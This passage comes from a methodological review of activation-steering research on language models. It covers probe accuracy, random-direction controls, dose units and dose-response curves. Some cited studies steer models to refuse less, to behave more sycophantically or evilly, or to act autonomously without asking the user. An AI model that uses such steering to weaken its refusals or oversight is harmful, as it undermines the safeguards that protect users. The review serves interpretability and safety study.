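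The probes for tool use and risk calibration read the same layer and were about equally accurate, with R² values of 0.792 and 0.795, but their directions were almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.017). Yap judged steering mainly by how often the model asked the user for help and how often it made any other tool call, which Yap calls proactive. The tool-use vector raised proactive calls by 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The risk vector reduced requests for help, but its best effect on proactive calls was 0.00. Yap concludes that the risk direction correlates with bold or cautious behaviour but does not help cause it.

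The general lesson is sound, but this direction is weak evidence for it. Yap defines risk calibration as a willingness to try new approaches, widen the scope of a task and tolerate uncertainty. An agent could become bolder in these ways without making more tool calls. Proactive calls are close to the definition of tool-use eagerness, so the comparison favoured the tool-use vector, which succeeded.

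Yap also recorded a measure more closely related to risk, the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files. The "inert" risk vector raised this share by 0.40 standard deviations, about as much as the tool-use vector raised proactive calls. The increase misses Yap's strict significance threshold for the main tests, and running code isn't always risky, but the result still suggests that the vector has some effect. In the same set of results, the risk vector has an effect of 0.26 on proactive calls at a multiplier of 2, which is hard to reconcile with a best effect of 0.00.

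Fifty tasks per condition are also too few to distinguish effects of this size. The largest autonomy effect Yap found at that multiplier was 1.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. An interval of similar width around 0.39 would run from about zero to 0.8, so the contrast between the two vectors could be partly chance. Yap also did not run a control with a random direction.

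#### One disposition or five?

All five vectors mainly made the model act without asking. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were requests for help from the user. The autonomy vector cut this to 5 per cent and raised proactive calls from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait, and the persistence vector made the model less persistent. Yap infers that agentic behaviour in this model lies mostly along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting alone. This axis describes behaviour rather than a direction in the activations, where the five vectors were nearly at right angles to one another.

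The scoring exaggerates the overlap. Yap scored an episode as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it did, so each score determines the other. A model that makes no tool calls also counts as fully autonomous. In the condition Yap reports for the risk vector, 70 per cent of tasks had no tool calls, compared with 38 per cent without steering. The vector's large effect on autonomy (1.29) may therefore be partly due to inactivity.

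The autonomy vector has better support. Steering with it reduced the share of tasks without tool calls to 30 per cent, and nearly half of the calls the model made ran code, which the unsteered model never did. The tool-use vector also tends to make the model act, but it produced mostly web searches, so the two vectors don't produce the same agent.

#### When the working vector did nothing

Yap's most useful result for interpreting failures comes from the autonomy vector. Adding it at every position with a multiplier of 2 raised proactive calls by 1.01 standard deviations. Adding it only while the model read its prompt raised them by 0.61, and adding it only while the model generated its response had an effect of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yap's explanation is that the model settles whether to ask or act while it reads the prompt, so steering during the response comes too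 late.

A researcher who had steered only during generation would have concluded that the autonomy direction was idle. In the toy model, pushing *a* has no effect once the later layers have read it. Yap did steer the risk vector at every position, so this mistake does not explain why the vector failed. But every attempt used the same layer, and the model might use the trait at another. To show that a direction is idle, an experiment needs to measure a suitable outcome and steer at several layers and positions. It also needs evidence that steering along some other direction in the same set-up can change the behaviour.

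### Does clear separation predict successful steering?

Even if accurate probes don't guarantee control, some other property of the activations might predict which traits steering can change. This question arose from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), which tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models. The paper defined steerability as the slope of the line relating the steering multiplier to the model's preference for the trait-matching answer. Average effects hid wide variation. In several datasets, steering shifted this preference the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Its success also depended on whether the matching answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these when making the vectors. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended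 to be easy in the other.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, looked for the cause in 36 similar datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun projected the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the steering direction and calculated how far apart the two groups lay:

d′ = distance between the two averages ÷ typical spread within a group

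If the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation in each group is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way in datasets with a higher d′, and also in datasets where the individual differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions. About a third of questions moved the wrong way across all the datasets, with a range of 3 to 50 per cent in single datasets. Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of eliciting each behaviour and got vectors that pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

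Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six models and 38 datasets. Their measure divides the squared distance between the averages by the total spread in all dimensions, and its correlation with steerability was 0.76. For the 26 persona datasets alone, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 across models. They also made artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of a feature. In these, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with how close the difference of averages came to the true direction. They attribute the pattern to poor separation producing a poor estimate of the right direction.

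Part of the correlation may come from how strongly each vector was applied. Both studies multiplied the raw difference of averages, so at the same multiplier a longer vector steered more strongly and produced a steeper slope. The length of that vector is also part of the separation measure. This effect could be large, because in Braun's data the individual differences were about equally long in every dataset, but where they disagreed in direction they partly cancelled and left a much shorter average. Weaker steering doesn't explain why more questions should move the wrong way, though, so separation probably also predicts something about the quality of the direction.

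These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's because they compared different things. Sadeghi and Becker compared several directions for one concept and found that the best separator was not the best for steering. Braun compared many traits, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai, using the difference of averages for each, and both papers found that the better-separated traits were easier to steer. Separation by a trained classifier is much weaker evidence that a trait is easy to steer. Braun found that classifiers could fully separate even the datasets that were hard to steer, but tested them on the same 1,000 activations used to train them. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 entries, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, even with random labels.

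Probe accuracy also does not reliably identify the best layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, a 2026 study of speech-recognition models, found no correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering in one set-up, and a correlation of 0.64 in another. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, a probe's confidence about a case had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on that case.

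The encouraging forecasts come from multiple-choice tests, in which a small change in the model's preference between two answers counts as success. They may not extend to conversation. Bas and Novak had a judge model score open-ended answers and found no correlation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. Their measure of separation also did not account for the spread within each group, so the disagreement could come from either the measure or the task. A study that applied both measures to both kinds of task, with every vector scaled to the same dose, could show which is responsible.

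## If steering works, has the right direction been found?

If adding a vector v to a model's activations makes the model sycophantic, then v is one vector with that effect. Calling v "the sycophancy direction" also implies that no other vector has this effect, and that the model's activations move along v when it is sycophantic without steering.

### Why many vectors can steer equally well

Venkatesh and Kurapath put this problem in mathematical form. Their argument starts from the logits, the scores a model computes for every possible next token. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the vector added:

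logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate of the activation changes. Now suppose that pushing along some vector n has no effect on any logit, so Jn = 0. Then:

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Adding v + n, v + 2n or v − 5n therefore produces the same output as adding v, so infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions steer equally well. The idle coordinate b in the toy model was such an n. If n has no effect on the output for any prompt, collecting more responses doesn't help, because the responses don't depend on how much of n a steering vector contains.

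The argument works only if such an n exists. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate. It has far more rows than columns, so in principle every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that in practice most directions have almost no effect. They count only 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B.

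Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which the activations varied appreciably. These counts show where the earlier layers put activations, but not how the later layers respond to them. A direction along which activations vary little could still have a large effect when a researcher pushes along it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions with little variation are the ones with little effect. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, as their definitions suggest, 200 prompts could not have produced a count above 199 in any model.

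Shafran and Geva measured the sensitivity of the output itself, so their results are better evidence that most directions have little effect. But the sensitive directions varied with the context, and n is undetectable only if it has no effect in any context where the researcher steers. The space of directions that meet this condition is therefore smaller than a measurement in one context suggests. The approximation's error also grows roughly as the square of the steering strength.

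### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for this effect in the same two models, using formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts by the usual subtraction and added it at the middle layer. Ready-made text classifiers then scored the responses. The researchers compared v with other vectors and treated a difference below 0.2 standard deviations (Cohen's d) as negligible.

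| Comparison | Difference in trait scores (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| v against v plus a random vector at right angles to it, averaged over 10 random vectors | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| The same comparison with 50 random vectors | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| v against the first principal component of the same activations | At most 0.25 |
| v against v plus a random vector, on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres | Up to about 0.7 |

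The most surprising result came from the principal component, whose cosine similarity to v ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. The two vectors were never close and sometimes pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the scores hardly differed. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone cannot justify claiming that a steering vector represents a concept.

Some of Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparisons don't meet their own standard. With 50 random vectors, the average difference exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. The differences of about 0.7 were for truthfulness and agreeableness, on prompts like those used to make the vectors. They attribute these differences to more variable classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides the difference by the spread of the scores, so greater variability should make d smaller.

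### Were the vectors strong enough to differ?

The more serious problem is the size of the random vectors. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with v plus a random vector, the random vector had length 1, but v was a raw difference of averages, and the paper does not state its length. If v has length 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns it by less than 6 degrees. The sum then has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with v, so it would be surprising if the two steered differently. They repeated the comparison at strengths up to 3, but the strength multiplies both parts of the sum, so the angle stays the same.

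The random vectors may have made almost no difference because they were small, and the scores fit this explanation. With ten random vectors, the average difference was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Two independent batches of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average by chance. If so, the scores don't show whether the later layers would have responded to larger random vectors.

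It is also unclear how much v changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot scores at several strengths, but none of their tables compares trait scores under v with scores under no steering. Two vectors that both do very little will look equivalent. This could explain why the scores for sentiment in Llama differed by only 0.19 even though the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. If v did make the text more positive, the part of the principal component along v pushed the other way, and the rest of it would have had to make up the difference. The principal component could also have pointed away from positive sentiment as a whole, because its sign is arbitrary unless someone chooses it.

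In one test, Venkatesh and Kurapath did use random vectors of the same length as v, and measured how far each intervention moved the logits. Adding a random vector at right angles to v moved them between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as adding v did. This is evidence against the idea that the random vectors were inert, because the logits would hardly have moved if the later layers had not responded to them.

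Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio from the same test. They divide the shift from adding a random vector to v by the shift from replacing v with a random vector. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they interpret as evidence that additions at right angles to v disturb the model less. But replacing v both removes v and adds something else. If those two changes cause equally large and unrelated shifts, the combined shift is √2 times as large as either, and the ratio is about 0.71 even if no direction is inert. Qwen's five ratios are close to that value, between 0.67 and 0.73.

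Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest that a random vector pushes the logits in scattered ways that cancel out, whereas v pushes them consistently towards the trait. This is plausible and would explain how the logits could move far without changing the trait. But if so, the two interventions produce different outputs that receive similar trait scores, which is a weaker equivalence than the one in the proof.

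Their conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. A trait score is a single number, and adding a small vector αv to the activation changes it by about α(g·v), where g lists the score's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. For a given α, all vectors with the same g·v therefore have about the same effect on the score. If the activation has 4,096 coordinates, these vectors fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. This is true even if every direction affects the model's output. The vectors may well differ in how they change other features of the text, such as its length or vocabulary, so a researcher who also measures those features can tell many of them apart.

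### Would a unique direction be enough?

Suppose, though, that a researcher had ruled out all the rivals except those that differ from v by an inert component. Those vectors would all share the active part that does the steering, so not knowing which of them is the right one would not weaken a claim about control.

An inert component in a steering vector would distort measurements made with that vector. In the toy model, (1, 0) and (1, 1) both raise flattery by 2, but the dot product of an activation of (1, 3) with the first vector is 1 and with the second is 4. Normalising the vectors to length 1 reduces this gap but doesn't close it. Lu and colleagues' evidence for persona drift consists of measurements of this kind, and an inert component in their axis would affect all of them without making the axis any less effective for steering. Ablation has the same weakness because it removes everything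 along the chosen vector, including the inert part.

Identifying exactly which part of the vector produces the effect would still show only how later layers respond when that part is added. A claim that the model represents a persona along this direction also needs evidence from ordinary use that activations move along it when the model adopts the persona, and that the persona's traits change together. Without that evidence, it remains possible that the vector works through a shortcut, such as making a few flattering words more likely, after which the model continues in the same manner.

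Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found a component of this sort in a vector for explaining things by analogy. Xu made the vector by subtracting activations on requests for technical explanations from activations on requests for analogies. About 10 per cent of its length came from a single token, "Imagine", which begins many analogies. At high steering strengths, this component overwhelmed the rest of the vector and the output collapsed. Xu then removed the component, which shortened the vector by only 1 to 5 per cent, and the remaining vector still steered the model towards analogies. The "Imagine" component had promoted a word associated with analogies rather than the practice of drawing them.

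### Steering with a random direction

If steering revealed how a model represents a behaviour, a random direction should not work. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that it can, provided the dose varies with the context. They studied 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation, positive sentiment and ornate vocabulary, in four models. None of the prompts asked for the target behaviour. Ordinary steering adds the same dose everywhere, whereas their method calculates a dose from each activation:

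h ← h + (c·h + c₀)d

The direction d stays fixed, while c and c₀, which set the dose, are trained on ten examples of the task. Hsu and colleagues compared directions extracted with a probe, random directions, and a "single neuron", meaning one coordinate of the residual stream at each layer. The table gives average success over the 11 tasks, in per cent.

| Direction | Dose | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
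|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32 | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| Random | Fixed | 32 | 36 | 25 | 23 |
| Random | Learned | 72 | 66 | 63 | 47 |
| Single neuron | Learned | 64 | 67 | 67 | 48 |
| Extracted | Fixed | 65 | 74 | 74 | 51 |
| Extracted | Learned | 87 | 88 | 84 | 59 |

In Qwen, a random direction with a learned dose worked better than the extracted direction with a fixed dose. The information about the task must have come from the dose, since the random direction contained none. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, the formula for the dose has about 131,000 trained numbers. The dose can be large on one token and negative on the next. As long as the later layers respond to the direction d at all, training can find a pattern of doses that changes the text in the required way. The method is more like a small fine-tuning run than like adding a constant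 vector.

Success with a learned dose is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found the right direction. Success with a fixed dose is better evidence, because random directions rarely achieved it. Still, the best fixed dose of a random direction raised average success in the 70B model by 13 points over no steering.

The differences between tasks are reassuring for work on personas. With learned doses, random directions worked about as well as the extracted ones on six tasks: arithmetic, programming, factual questions, translation, avoiding repetition and refusing unsafe requests. They did worse on the other five, which included the two closest to a persona's manner, positive sentiment and ornate vocabulary. A fixed dose of the extracted direction already worked well on both. Hsu and colleagues did not steer personas directly, so this is only a hint that the choice of direction matters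 more for character than for skills.

They also tested the directions as detectors. Averaged over layers, the extracted directions identified the relevant concept 93 to 97 per cent of the time and random directions 66 to 68 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But at the best layer for each task, random directions reached 85 to 96 per cent. Steering a model and detecting the concept at one well-chosen layer may therefore not be enough to distinguish a direction from a random one.

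### Random directions as a control

Researchers more often use random directions as a control, as Xu did in Gemma 2 9B. The analogy vector raised a combined score for analogy, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) steer by rotating activations within a plane. They found that using a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

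But random vectors are not always harmless. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered OLMo 3.1 32B as it wrote stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social, meaning it would change a relationship or the characters' standing, and steered with the probe's direction. For each strength, they generated 100 stories with the direction added, 100 with it subtracted, 100 with a random direction of the same size and 100 without steering. The table shows the change in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

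| Intervention | Strength 16, against no steering | Strength 16, against random | Strength 32, against no steering | Strength 32, against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social direction added | +17.1 | +23.7 | +26.1 | +33.9 |
| Social direction subtracted | −24.4 | −17.8 | −32.7 | −24.9 |
| Random direction added | −6.6 | – | −7.8 | – |

The random direction reduced the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 points, and neither confidence interval included zero. The probe's direction had larger effects with the intended signs, so the study still shows specific control. Subtracting the probe's direction looks more powerful than adding it when the baseline is no steering, but less powerful when the baseline is the random direction.

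It isn't clear which comparison is fairer, because Jung and colleagues used only one random direction. The 7-point fall might be typical of random vectors of that size, or it might be peculiar to that one. Using several would settle this and also allow a simple test. If the real direction has a larger effect than each of 19 random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20. With one random direction it is 1 in 2, however many stories the model writes, because more stories only make the comparison between those two vectors more precise.

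Steering with random directions can also produce effects that look meaningful. Danilov and colleagues had selected sparse-autoencoder features partly by requiring a consistent effect on the text. As a control, they ran the same steering test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, matching their sizes to those of the real features. Of these random directions, 72 per cent passed at the early layer, 60 per cent at the middle layer and 40 per cent at the late layer. Some had effects that a reader could name, such as making the text melancholic. A consistent, describable change in the text is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful.

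None of the random directions made the model act more like the Assistant or mention being an AI, though, and the paper's account of the default persona depends on features with those effects. Such features are uncommon even among the real ones (8 of 108 at the early layer, 5 of 225 at the middle one and 2 of 196 at the late one). If the 86 random directions that passed had produced Assistant-like effects at the same rates, there would have been three or four such cases. Finding none is decent evidence that the effect is specific to real features, but most of that evidence comes from the early layer.

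A fair control needs more than random vectors of the same length. A researcher who tries many layers and doses and reports the best should run the same search with the random directions. Vectors drawn evenly from all directions may also be too easy to beat, since real activations vary mostly along a few dimensions and most random vectors barely overlap with them. A harder test would split the responses into two groups at random and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. The resulting vector lies where the model's activations normally vary but has no systematic relation to the trait. The same points apply when researchers block a direction during fine-tuning and compare the result with blocking a random one.

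### Steering in both directions

If adding a vector increases a trait, subtracting it should reduce that trait. Gemma 4 31B failed this test in Jung and colleagues' pilot study. At a strength of 8, subtracting the social direction cut the share of social events by 13.9 points, as intended, but adding it also cut the share, by 11.7 points. Most of the stories had degenerated, 29 of 30 with subtraction and 22 of 30 with addition. At higher strengths, every steered story was degenerate and contained no events, which counted as a score of zero.

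The random control would not have exposed this problem. A random direction of the same size produced no degenerate stories in Gemma, so to a researcher who had only subtracted the social direction, the steering would have appeared to work, with a large effect that the control lacked. Pushing along the social direction damaged the model more than a random push did, but it did not control how social the stories were.

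The test only works if the trait can both increase and decrease. For example, a model that never flatters can't be steered to flatter less. Xu dealt with this by subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies, and the analogy score fell from 3.22 to 2.41.

Both strengthening and suppressing a direction can also change what a researcher thinks it represents. Danilov and colleagues found 92 features that made text more literary when strengthened. Suppressing 11 of them, including the two tied to Immersive Simulation Mode, brought back the Assistant or its manner. A researcher who had only strengthened these 11 might have labelled them "literary style", and one who had only suppressed them might have said they controlled the default persona.

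### Movement that comes from the geometry

Some researchers judge steering by its effect on activations instead of text. They add a vector at one layer and measure how far later activations move along a persona axis. Part of that movement is automatic. A vector of length 2 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the axis raises the projection by 0.6, and the residual stream carries the change forward even if no later layer responds. A random vector with the same length and cosine similarity would raise it by the same amount. Danilov and colleagues call this automatic part the passive contribution and try to separate it from the active contribution, which the later layers produce.

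The researchers could not calculate the passive part exactly, because later layers reshape whatever enters the stream. They estimated it by steering with 40 randomly chosen features. At each later layer, they fitted a straight line to predict how much movement each random feature caused from its cosine similarity to the axis. The line estimates how far any feature should move activations through geometry alone, and movement beyond that counts as active. For instance, if the line predicts a movement of 0.6 and the feature causes 1.5, the active contribution is 0.9.

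After this correction, strengthening each of the 11 features still moved activations towards role-played characters, and suppressing it moved them towards the Assistant. At the layer where each feature had its largest effect, the gap between strengthening and suppressing it exceeded the prediction by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' results. If those results followed a normal curve, very few random features would reach 3.7, but about one in six would exceed 1.0. The paper's p-values, mostly below one in a million, show only that a feature's effect was consistent across 40 prompts, which could be equally true of a random feature's effect.

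### Testing whether two vectors share a mechanism

All these controls compare a vector with directions that should not work, so none of them distinguishes it from another vector that also works. Braun found such alternatives in experiments, as did Yoo and colleagues.

A researcher with two vectors that both produce a trait could split the second into a part that lies along the first and a part at right angles to it, and steer with each part at the same strength. If only the part along the first vector produces the trait, the two vectors probably act through the same mechanism, and their differences are mostly noise or components that have no effect. If the part at right angles also produces it, more than one direction can produce the trait, and steering alone cannot show which of them the model normally uses.

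## What does a dose-response curve show?

A dose-response curve plots how strongly a trait appears against the size of the vector a researcher adds. The point at dose zero is the model's unsteered behaviour, and a negative dose means subtracting the vector. A full curve can often distinguish a vector that adjusts the trait from one that changes the text by damaging the model, which a test at a single dose cannot do. This works only if the researcher measures the dose in sensible units and counts the damaged responses.

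### Why raw coefficients mislead

Raw coefficients can't be compared across models, partly because activations differ greatly in size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured activations at the layer they steered in three chat models. The average length was 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A vector of length 10 is therefore 29 per cent of a typical activation in Llama but only 0.6 per cent in Qwen. The relative dose that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used corrects for this:

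dose = |α| × length of v ÷ typical length of h

The result still depends on which activations count as typical. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged over the prompt's tokens, but activations in Qwen's responses had an average length of only about 840. A vector of length 1,000 is a dose of 0.63 by the first average and 1.19 by the second. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this choice by scaling the vector to each token's activation, while *How Far Can You Steer?* uses one average for the whole layer.

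Raw coefficients can produce false findings. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With raw coefficients, the effect seemed to grow steadily with model size. But the raw vector's length varied between 12 and 27 per cent of the activation's, with no regular relation to model size. The researchers then used relative doses and chose the layer and dose for each model on a separate set of concepts. Steering worked at every size, and the trend was no longer significant, although a moderate increase remained possible. Changing the scoring method or the way of choosing the layer and dose also removed the trend, so the units were only part of the problem.

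The same relative dose can also have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a model whose activations were about 75 in size at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. Its steering coefficients scaled with that size, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. The paper attributes the incoherence to the extra force. But if the vector grew in proportion to the activations, the relative dose was the same at both layers, and layer 24 tolerated it less well because it is close to the output, with few layers left to dampen a disturbance.

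### Doses within the model's normal range

A relative dose doesn't show whether the model ever produces activations like the steered ones without steering. To check this, a researcher can compare the dose with the gap between the average activations with and without the trait. In the earlier example with two-entry activations, responses without the trait projected to 2.8 on average and responses with it to 7.8. Adding 5 units therefore moves a typical response without the trait from 2.8 to 7.8, while adding 35 moves it to 37.8, probably far beyond anything the model produces in ordinary use.

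The natural gap is often small compared with the activations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that reads images and text, found activations of length 244 to 391 and steering vectors of length 33 to 59. The natural gap in that model corresponds to a dose of about 0.14, within the range of 0.12 to 0.27 that Wu and colleagues measured for concepts. A dose of 1 would have been about seven times the natural gap, so the researchers chose a smaller scale.

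The later layers learned to process activations in this normal range. If a small dose changes the trait, they are probably responding much as they do when the trait arises without steering. If the trait appears only at several times the natural gap, just before the text becomes incoherent, the layers are processing inputs unlike any in training, and the trait might come from a mechanism that the model never otherwise uses. A graded effect within the normal range that reverses when the researcher subtracts the vector is therefore better evidence that the direction represents the trait, though other vectors could have the same effect.

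### Gradual rises and sudden jumps

A steady internal change can produce a curve that looks abrupt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements. They chose statements typical of personas that the model rarely adopts, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They steered the model towards each persona and also put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. A short formula predicted the average probability of a persona-like answer at doses left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98:

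log-odds = b + a × dose + evidence from the examples

The log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of the persona's answer. If p is 2 per cent without steering (log-odds of −3.9) and each unit of dose adds 2 to the log-odds, then p is 2, 13, 53, 89 and 98 per cent at doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model seems to switch character between doses of 1 and 2, although the log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Examples in the prompt raise the starting log-odds, so the jump comes at a smaller dose.

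A jump alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has two distinct personas with a threshold between them. Some jumps come from the answer format, as Frising and Balcells concluded about the jumps in their forced-choice test. The formula held only over a limited range of doses, and steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

In the formula, b sets the model's behaviour with no steering and no examples, and a measures how strongly the model responds to the vector. A smooth curve is evidence about a, so it can show that steering controls a trait without showing that the trait is part of the default persona. The psychopathic persona, for example, had a smooth curve even though the model rarely gave that persona's answers by default.

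In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give a more general reason to expect smooth curves. They studied a simplified language model in which each concept is a set of words and the steering vector is the usual difference of averages. They proved that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases. They then tested 12 concepts in 11 real models, and a judge model's scores mostly followed the same shape. The concepts included evil and sycophancy, but also mathematics, coding and medicine. A smooth curve for medicine shows that the vector brings up medical language, but few people would infer that the model has a medical identity.

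Even a strong, graded effect may not be specific to one persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the Assistant's choices between tasks and steered with the probe's direction. As the coefficient rose from −0.06 to +0.06, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. These probabilities are averages over six persona prompts, and the effect was large under each one. In open-ended answers, steering appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, so the direction seems to strengthen whatever the active persona prefers. The curve's symmetry is less informative than it looks, because swapping the two tasks turns its negative half into its positive half.

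### When steering works in only one direction

*How Far Can You Steer?* compared how adding and subtracting steering vectors changed open-ended answers from four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It chose doses in advance, using multiple-choice tests of each behaviour and a limit on the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which were steered.

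| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Adding the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy, and subtracting it reduced sycophancy. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal, even though the average score was below the maximum. This could mean that refusal depends on the direction but needs something else to trigger it, or that steering disturbed the model enough to weaken its refusals. Steering with a random direction at the same dose could help distinguish these explanations, but the study used such controls only in its multiple-choice tests.

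Steering in either direction along the vector increased hallucination, which looks more like general disturbance than control of a trait. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour, and the vectors came from multiple-choice answers, so the results don't rule out a direction that increases refusal or hallucination when steered one way and decreases it when steered the other.

### When a new behaviour replaces the old one

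Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found curves that fell because the model began to speak in a different voice. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, including one in Qwen that the usual procedure would label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model disclaimed personal thoughts or emotions. They then asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

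| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer, per cent | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Neither direction produced more disclaimers. At +500, a dose of about 0.32 by the prompt average, many answers took on a contemplative voice, and one described the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". A researcher who tested only this dose might have called the feature "contemplation" instead. The new voice also displaced statements about being an AI, so a drop in their rate would be poor evidence that the model had moved smoothly away from an AI identity.

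At +500, all of Qwen's answers passed a standard check for repeated words and very short answers. But only 12 of 96 passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Gemma gave a clearer example. Subtracting a similar feature at a dose of about 0.26 cut disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6 to 100 per cent, and 88.9 per cent of the steered answers passed the stricter check.

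Another Qwen feature had a similar rise and fall, but the apparent change in behaviour was a breakdown in the text. At the highest dose, 88.9 per cent of outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switch. They say this is because Qwen's text has already deteriorated at the doses where its voice changes, so the screen doesn't establish how common such switches are.

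### Why strong steering destroys coherence

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why a model's output depends less on the prompt at extreme doses. A transformer rescales its final activation before it computes the scores for the next token. As the added vector grows, it makes up more of that activation, and the prompt's contribution shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. At very high doses of their "evil" vector, the most likely tokens included "murderous" and "deadly", whatever the question.

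As steering strength increases, most words related to the target concept become more likely at first, then less likely as a few words crowd out the rest. A model that keeps repeating those few words can still score highly for the concept even though it no longer answers the question. In other cases, the output becomes mostly punctuation and the concept disappears.

The damage begins well before this point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that, for small doses, a well-trained model gets worse at predicting ordinary text in proportion to the square of the dose, so doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the damage. The target's probability at first changes roughly in proportion to the dose, so a small dose can have a visible effect with little damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* also found that larger doses went with worse prediction of Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82).

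### Fifty behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B

Bas and Novak provide the broadest set of curves for personas. Their 50 behaviours covered personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, formatting habits, and named people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. They computed a vector for each behaviour from five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, each paired with 20 questions. They then added the vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 on expression of the trait, coherence, and relevance to the question.

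Trait scores usually rose at low coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering. The peak is the point in this set-up where the damage from stronger steering starts to outweigh the gain in the trait, so it doesn't measure how strongly the model can express the trait.

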